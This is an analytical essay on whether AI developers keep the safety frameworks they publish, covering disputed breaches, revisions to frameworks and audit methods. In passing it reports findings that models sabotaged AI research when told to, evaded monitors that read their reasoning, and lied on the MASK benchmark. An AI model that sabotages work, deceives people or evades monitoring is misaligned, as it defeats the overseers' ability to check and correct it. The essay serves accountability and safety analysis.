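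Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research in short, simple tasks when told to do so. Apollo noted that gains like this may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do something. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI broke its framework even if OpenAI's reading of it is correct. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have treated the model as autonomous for the same reason. This is a good argument about consistency, but the framework has no general rule that OpenAI must treat a model as having every ability it cannot rule out. The framework leaves the decision about thresholds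 to "holistic judgment".

The verdict on this clause is "disputed", though the critics have the better case. California's law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public if it sincerely believed its reading. But the exemption would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework.

The promise took effect with large-scale use inside OpenAI, not with the public release. That use may have begun before the release, but the system card gives no date for it. Outsiders learned of the problem because OpenAI discussed internal use in a document about a public release. A company that left the subject out would be much harder to catch.

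OpenAI kept to its interpretation in March 2026, when the system card for its next High cyber model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, again relied on a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy. The card added that similar models had shown limited coherence and persistence when OpenAI's staff used them. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model involved, which shows the danger of relying on a company's estimate of what its models cannot do, although the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous five months earlier.

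### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three more times. By then the law applied to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts a model's risks into tiers from 1 to 3. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier for any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

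OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations, which matches its description of the document when announcing it.

The charge assumes a promise to publish the tiers that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not clearly make. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. OpenAI could arguably keep that promise by publishing a full account of its tests without mentioning a tier.

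Forlini describes four categories of risk with three tiers each, but the framework defines tiers for only three of the categories. At most nine tiers are therefore missing across the three releases, not twelve. Readers can also work out some of them from the ratings that OpenAI did publish:

| Category | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High matches Tier 2, and Critical matches Tier 3 | Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, fits Tier 3 |
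| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical for biology and chemistry match Tiers 2 and 3 | The published rating indicates the tier for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Nothing, because OpenAI has not defined any tiers |
| Loss of control | A partial match with AI self-improvement | Not enough to assign a tier |

The charge is strongest on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive people, and whether it can escape monitoring. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, which gives it some excuse for not applying them with confidence, but it chose to put them in its legal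 framework.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models in the Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests where researchers told them to do so. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The definition of Tier 2 includes being able to evade this kind of monitoring reliably, so the evasion findings are relevant to whether Astra belongs in Tier 2 or higher. OpenAI published only part of the evidence on this question and did not publish its conclusion.

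An auditor should split the charge into three:

- Whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers by name is disputed, and the wording favours OpenAI.
- Whether it assigned tiers internally and reviewed them before each release is not verifiable from outside, although its records should show it.
- Whether it published enough about loss of control is disputed, and here the critics have the better case. OpenAI listed this as one of its main risks, and California requires a public summary of the risk assessment for each new frontier model.

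These verdicts are as of 14 September 2026, when Fortune published the accusation. A company can add to its system cards after a release, so an auditor should recheck them before repeating the accusation and record the date of any addition.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The clearest breach involves xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that one week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, but by Gallagher's account the limit had no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that loss of control may be a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

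xAI could have made a better defence from the framework's own language, which describes its thresholds as ones that the company "may utilize". If that phrase cancels the limit, though, the limit never promised anything. "Broken" is the fairer verdict. xAI's next disputed score was much closer to the line: it later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

xAI had also missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for publishing a framework. It released a draft that month, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the more complete version came six months later. An auditor who accepted the draft would be rewarding a company for publishing a document with the right title.

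Google's two cases are less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. People were already using the model, so the experimental label did little to reduce their need for safety information. But Google had not promised to publish within a set number of days, so "disputed" is a better verdict than "broken".

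On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This improvement looks like a material increase, although one benchmark does not show that a model has become more dangerous.

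The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

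That inference is plausible, but it rests mainly on timing. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, is also about conducting evaluations, not publishing them. Google says it conducted them, but outsiders cannot check, so the promise belongs under "not verifiable". The exchange still shows that asking twice can help, because Google's second answer included information its first had left out.

The allegation against Anthropic concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 with a system card and a risk assessment. Some large companies had already been using the model for several weeks. Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP by Not Publishing Mythos Risk*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion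 of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic may have violated this requirement, the summary argues, because it published no such discussion when the first partners got access.

On 7 April Anthropic extended access to about 40 more invited organisations, which the post treats as a public deployment. The post argues that if this was public, giving the model to the first group was public too. Anthropic could reply that neither was public in the ordinary sense of the word, and that it published the analysis in April voluntarily. It could also say that the public announcement distinguished the April release from the earlier one. The verdict is "disputed", and the framework's wording gives Anthropic a stronger defence than OpenAI had over GPT-5.3-Codex.

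Anthropic's policy has a separate rule for some models that the company uses only internally. It must publish the discussion within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The post's author expected Anthropic to argue that it had met this deadline. Only Anthropic knows whether and when it made that decision, so outsiders cannot verify compliance. Smith's summary includes no response from Anthropic. The post's author thought the delay mattered little for safety, and was more worried that Anthropic might be unable to follow a checklist.

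### Why the cases do not give a compliance rate

The number of these cases is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because watchdogs look for suspected breaches and do not normally report when a company releases a model and does everything its framework required. OpenAI would rank worst on such a count, since the Midas Project has accused it over four releases in eight months.

Calculating a breach rate requires counting the releases without breaches too. Suppose a watchdog reports six breaches in a year, and all six are real. The same list could reflect a breach rate of 7.5% if companies made 20 releases that year and each triggered four clauses (6 of 80 promises broken), or 0.6% if they made 100 releases and each triggered ten clauses (6 of 1,000).

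The public argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one clause, but the full check found that the release triggered at least five. OpenAI complied with three of them. The other two are the disputed clause and one that can't be verified, so the failure rate for these five is between 0% and 40%. This range can't be extended to OpenAI's other releases, because the Midas Project chose this one for its apparent breach.

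Watchdogs are also more likely to catch companies that make specific commitments and disclose more. xAI set an exact limit and published the score that exceeded it. OpenAI published an explanation of why it had not applied a safeguard. Violations would be much harder to find at a company with vague promises and a two-page system card, and a company without a framework has none to violate. Mowshowitz sees this as a weakness of California's law, because it punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

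The number of violations also depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI's missing tiers could count as one violation (one decision repeated three times), three (one for each release), or nine (one for each missing tier). Auditors need to choose a unit before they start. The most useful unit is probably a single clause applied to a single release, because auditors can also use it to count the promises a company kept.

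### What a full audit would need

To measure compliance, an auditor would have to check every release in a period, or a fair sample of them. The auditor would first need a complete list of releases, drawn up before anyone looks for breaches. Companies' release notes would supply most of it, but the auditor would need a rule for borderline cases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, significant agents it uses only internally, major changes to how people can use an existing model, and some incremental updates. OpenAI also offered a faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex, called Codex-Spark, which Mowshowitz thinks is a distinct model, so the auditor would have to decide whether to count it separately. The rule would also have to cover previews and limited releases to partners, as the Google and Anthropic cases show.

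The auditor would also need dated copies of every framework and system card. For each release, a lawyer or someone else used to close reading could then list the clauses that applied. The hardest clauses to check depend on ratings that the company gives its own models. If a company wrongly rates a model below a threshold, an auditor who relies on the published rating will conclude that no safeguard was due and record no violation.

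An auditor also needs a rule for ambiguous clauses. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and an auditor could do the same with safety frameworks, since companies write them alone and can fix unclear wording at any time. This rule would have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute against OpenAI and given companies a reason to write clearly. It would also penalize companies for honest drafting mistakes, so the auditor should report how many verdicts depend on it.

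Checking eight clauses for each of ten releases per company, across five companies, would require 400 judgements. This is manageable, since Wang and colleagues made 480 in their study of the White House commitments, with two people scoring each one. Companies would need time to reply to each draft verdict, and the final report would have to include the promises they kept.

If a full audit cost too much, a random sample would still be far better than a list of suspected breaches. Suppose an auditor picks 20 releases at random from a long list and finds no breach in any of them. If *p* is the true share of releases with a breach, the chance of this happening is

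(1 − *p*)^20.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The auditor could therefore say with reasonable confidence that fewer than about one release in seven had a breach the check can detect, a conclusion that watchdog reports can't support, however many there are.

Public documents would still leave many clauses unverified, especially those about security and internal use. Some of the missing evidence should exist, because OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. For GPT-5.3-Codex, those records should show what evidence about autonomy the group saw. An auditor would also want to know when large-scale internal use began, and whether anyone raised the misalignment requirement before the system card was nearly finished.

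## Tracking changes to the promises themselves

A release check compares what a company did with the framework in force on the release date. A company can pass every check without doing what it first promised if it changes the text before the promise falls due. Suppose a company made ten promises in 2023, later withdrew four without doing what they required, and kept five of the other six. It would have kept 83% of the promises still in force, but only half of those it made in 2023.

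Outsiders can calculate the second figure only if someone has saved the 2023 text. The withdrawn promises may well be the ones the company was least likely to keep, as with the climate targets that vanished.

### How to compare versions

The auditor needs every version of the framework and the date each took effect. The auditor then splits the versions into clauses, matches each old clause with whatever replaced it, and records whether the promise became stronger, weaker or clearer, or disappeared. The record also includes whether the company mentioned the change in its announcement, only in a change log, or nowhere, and how many days separated the change from the event that would have triggered the old promise.

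"Clearer" is the easiest label to abuse, because a company can call almost any weakening a clarification. A useful test is to look for a case that the old wording covered and the new wording does not. If one exists, the change weakened the promise, even if it also made the wording clearer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best document to try this on, because Anthropic has revised it eight times since September 2023 and keeps the old versions online. As of May 2026, its archive linked marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most, so outsiders have to compare those by hand.

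The table shows some of the more important changes.

| Version | Change | Direction | Notice | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing interval goes from three months to six | Weaker | Announced, with reasons | After Anthropic had missed the old interval |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next safety level in advance | Removed | Change log, but not the website notice | 52 days before the trigger |
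| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Stronger | Announced | Trigger not reached |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Announced, with reasons in the change log | 8 days before the trigger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Removed | Reasons published at length | No known trigger |
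| 3.0, February 2026 | Threshold for automating a junior researcher's work | Removed | Not in the announcement | 14 days after Anthropic said it was getting hard to rule out |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside review of risk reports | Stronger | Announced | Not tied to a trigger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Weaker | Change log, with reasons | The month before the August report |

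### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the next level of risk. Anthropic had not worked out the higher levels, so it promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to keep the company from reaching one dangerous level without a plan for the next.

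In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the same day that the company had still not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 policy had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was getting close to that level, and Obsolete found none in the new policy.

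Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March, less than two months before the release. In the change log at the back of the policy, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The notice on its website for the same date describes the new promise but omits the old one.

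The promise therefore counts as "withdrawn", with a notice that most readers would have missed. Obsolete had to update its article to say that a document linked from Anthropic's website did discuss the change. Auditors should therefore check everywhere a company might have recorded a change before calling it silent.

The new promise was much easier to keep, because a company can "reconsider" a list in one meeting without changing anything. Under the old promise, anyone could have checked whether Anthropic had published a definition of ASL-4 and the accompanying tests.

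On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the change log cites no new evidence for it, and the timing meant Anthropic had less to do before it could say it met the standard.

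### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to put adequate safeguards in place before training or deploying any model that could cause a catastrophe. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed that language and moved the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

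Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, since researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that the strictest level of security was not currently possible for anyone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

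Anthropic changed the promise because it expected competition to make it hard to keep. It argues that if a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a reason that matters more to auditors. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong motive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. But if he is right that the pressure existed, a clean record under a strict promise could partly reflect lenient judgements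 about whether models had crossed thresholds, and an auditor would have to check those judgements before crediting the company with keeping its promise.

Gallagher recalls that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Gallagher concludes, much as Anthropic did, that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. But Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, while Anthropic kept writing its own and made them more modest.

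Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use an escape clause to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while admitting high risk in a report probably won't.

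People disagree about how firm Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was. Karnofsky calls it "implied", though he also describes the move away from it as the biggest change in version 3.0. Williams and Freund consider it stronger than that, saying Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who took it that way. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't settle the question, because it explains the new structure at length without using the word "pause".

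The rewrite removed another promise, one that Anthropic was much closer to having to keep. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold and left only a much higher one.

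In the meantime, Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 because it did not want to rely on its own subjective judgement about the threshold. An auditor should still record that the company dropped a testable duty shortly after saying that the duty might soon apply.

### What replaced the old promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. The roadmap is a public list of goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

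Some of these goals are more testable than the promises they replaced. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of being able to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The page keeps the original wording and target date beside the result, as a good tracker would, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded it.

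EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. Anyone will be able to check at least whether the framework appears on time.

But these goals serve a different purpose from the old promise, since a company could meet every goal on its roadmap while deploying a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. Williams and Freund make the related point that the risk reports give the public much more information but mostly rely on Anthropic to report on itself.

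### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission, the power to ask for an outside review of a risk report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each time it redacts something from a public risk report, which Anthropic says it was already doing. The same version also lets a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

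Version 3.3, of 26 May, shows why one-line entries in a change log are not enough. Anthropic wrote in the log only that this version "refines our approach" to publishing analyses of individual models between risk reports. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was about this rule. Under the earlier wording, as the critic read it, the comparison was between a new model and those in the latest risk report. The comparison is now with every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, including in a system card. System cards come out more often than risk reports, so the duty to publish an analysis should arise less often. The change will affect the next case, though it came too late to affect the verdict on Mythos Preview.

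Anthropic also twice revised its threshold for automating AI research. In April it specified that the rate of AI progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. The earlier text could be read as including this case, so by the test above the July revision made the threshold narrower as well as clearer.

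Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company bases this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before, says that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, because the policy requires this only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold.

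If Anthropic made these revisions to avoid crossing the threshold, the revisions didn't work for long. The announcement also fits Karnofsky's claim that companies find it easier to admit to dangerous capabilities when doing so doesn't force them to stop. It supports the claim only weakly, because a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons not to hide such capabilities from investors.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

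OpenAI replaced its whole framework in April 2025 and published a list of the main changes. For example, it said it would stop tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and would handle it through other policies.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compared the two versions and found a change missing from the list. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. The 2025 framework called for such tests only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, which it did not do with its leading models.

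OpenAI released its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, the day after it published the new framework. The old promise would have applied to both. OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop the test. Fine-tuning a model for each kind of misuse takes time, and customers who can't freely fine-tune a model can't use a version tuned for misuse. But a company with good reasons for dropping a test can include them in its list of changes.

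### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Several other frameworks include a similar provision.

| Framework | Situation | Consequence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | An "extreme emergency" |
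| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | It must press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Anthropic must match them, and delay its models if necessary | Strong evidence about all of them |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close to a comparable model | Anthropic must show that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary | Clear evidence of its lead |
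| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | It must say so publicly, not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Google may not adopt some of its own | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's model already makes the same attack possible | Meta's model may not cross the threshold | The threshold asks whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack |

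Meta's clause is the least obvious because the framework never labels it an exception. It works as one because of the word "uniquely", since once one company has released a dangerous model, the next one adds less that is unique.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard protects the public less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if two companies have such clauses and each considers the other's safeguards slightly weaker than its own, both can loosen their rules without breaking a promise. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the two companies agree on whose safeguards are stronger.

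Anthropic widened its clause between 2023 and 2024. The first version required an emergency, while the second required only that a rival was passing the same threshold with weaker protection. Version 3.0 then replaced strict default safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if others were careless, with looser ones that it must raise if others are careful or far behind. Both arrangements could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. The strict rule used to stay in place in that situation and now never takes effect.

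OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check from outside because it requires a public statement. OpenAI would break its framework if it lowered a safeguard because of a rival without saying so publicly. Checking Anthropic's clauses would require finding out what the company knows about its competitors.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The report was probably based on that month's AI Safety Index. The companies may have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same competition, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

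### Learning or escape

Companies say they revise their frameworks because they learn from using them, and sometimes that is clearly true. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that the early forms of this ability were not dangerous enough to justify that, so it changed the threshold to trigger more testing instead. The same revision added a threshold for speeding up AI research, which a company looking only to escape its commitments would not have done.

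Other changes from that month are harder to classify. Anthropic dealt with three of its four admitted lapses at least partly by changing the policy's text. It lengthened the testing interval it had missed, rewrote an ambiguous rule about replacing tests, and dropped a required safety margin between current models and the next threshold after finding that its tests could not measure one. Dropping the margin was a fair response to a rule that nobody could follow, but it left the policy without a margin of any stated size.

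Revising a promise just before it takes effect is the most obvious sign that a company is trying to escape it, but this timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies learn most about a promise when they are about to carry it out, so honest revisions will also cluster then. An honest company can explain what it learned. Anthropic did this when it changed its testing interval, saying that deadlines every three months had forced its teams to rush. It gave no such explanation when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4.

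Whether a company announces a change is better evidence, because it has little reason not to unless it would prefer that people didn't notice. By this measure, OpenAI's missing entry on fine-tuned models looks worse than Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment, even though the pause commitment was far more important.

It also helps if the company said in advance what would make it change its mind. Anthropic's old policy named such a condition, a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 without claiming that this had happened. Its reasons were broader, and it counts in favour of the critics that people already knew about some of them in 2023, such as the difficulty of stopping states from stealing a model.

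The most useful test of a replacement promise is whether it is as easy to fail as the original. Anthropic's replacement for its promise to define ASL-4 does poorly on this test. The replacement for its pause commitment is mixed, because outsiders can now check more of what Anthropic publishes but less of what it would refuse to do.

Anthropic has since held back models without any promise requiring it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the systems that detect misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions make it less likely that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment simply to avoid ever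 pausing. But the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders have no way to tell when the company has come to believe that.

Companies could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by delaying any change that weakens a promise. If such changes took effect only after six months, Anthropic would have had to define ASL-4 before releasing Opus 4, and OpenAI would have had to run its fine-tuned tests on o3. But a company would sometimes have to spend six months following a rule it knew to be useless. It could reduce this harm by publishing its results under both the old and the new wording during that time, which would also show what the change had let it avoid.

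## When keeping the promise costs the company something

Publishing a system card or answering a survey costs a company little and may help it win customers. Holding back a model that is nearly ready to sell is expensive, so a company that does this because of its framework gives outsiders a better reason to believe its other promises. But companies also delay products for reasons unrelated to safety.

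### When a cost is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can infer something about an applicant from a degree even if the applicant learned nothing useful. This works only if less able people find studying harder, so that fewer of them get degrees.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this kind of theory to AI developers. It argues that a company's statement of ethical commitment can't show ethical intent by itself, because such statements would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. The signal is therefore less informative if a company can easily send it without doing what it stands for. Companies can send cheap signals without changing much, but expensive ones may be incompatible with staying competitive.

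Suppose an act costs a company *C* and improves its reputation by an amount worth *R*. A company that cares only about its image will act if *R* is greater than *C*. A company that also cares about safety, and puts a value *S* on it, will act if *R* + *S* is greater than *C*. The act tells the two companies apart only if

*R* < *C* < *R* + *S*.

Suppose *R* is $50 million and *S* is $100 million. Both companies would pay for a $10 million safeguard, only the sincere company would accept a $100 million delay, and neither would accept a $400 million delay. But *R* can change. After a scandal, a visible show of caution might be worth $200 million, and both companies would then accept the $100 million delay.

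Real companies are less predictable than this, so it is better to use probabilities. In the earlier invented example, a published system card raised an outsider's confidence that a company is sincere only from 50% to 51%. Suppose 30% of sincere companies would accept a costly delay and only 5% of the others would. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so seeing a company accept the delay would raise the same outsider's confidence from 50% to 86%.

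Other causes of delay quickly weaken this evidence. Suppose both kinds of company also have a 20% chance of delaying for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of chips. The chance of a delay is now 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44% for the sincere company and 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24% for the other. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.8, and the outsider should be only 65% confident that the company is sincere.

### Adopting a policy and ignoring it

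The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal policies because society expects them to, then keep their daily work separate so that the policies don't get in the way. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Organisations that do it tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between policy and practice.

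James Westphal and Edward Zajac found an example in large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors tend to like such announcements, but they don't oblige a company to buy any shares. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) reports that companies were less likely to follow through when top executives had more power over the board, and when the people in charge had experience of adopting policies without carrying them out or ties to companies that had done so. The finding about power is a reason to check who can overrule a company's safety staff. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

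In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell add that an organisation can faithfully carry out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. They think this is becoming more common because outside monitoring makes it harder to ignore a policy altogether. For an AI company, this would mean complying with an inadequate framework. A company can likewise spend heavily, and in good faith, on a safeguard that doesn't work.

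The chemical industry has a closer parallel to AI frameworks. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. In its early years the program had no outside verification and no explicit penalties.

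Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the program began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

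Dirtier firms may also have found it harder to improve, so slow progress does not prove that the program had no effect. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 1,867 plants and 980 firms from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They used regulatory pressure on the parent firm to predict membership, assuming that this pressure did not otherwise affect an individual plant's pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program.

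A promise can be evidence against the company making it. If 30% of dirty firms and 20% of clean ones join a program, an outsider who thought a firm was 50% likely to be clean should lower that estimate to 40% after learning that it joined. Nobody knows whether anything similar is true of AI frameworks. There are far too few companies to test it, and AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, which let researchers measure pollution without relying on what Responsible Care members reported to their own association.

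### The July dispute over OpenAI's red line

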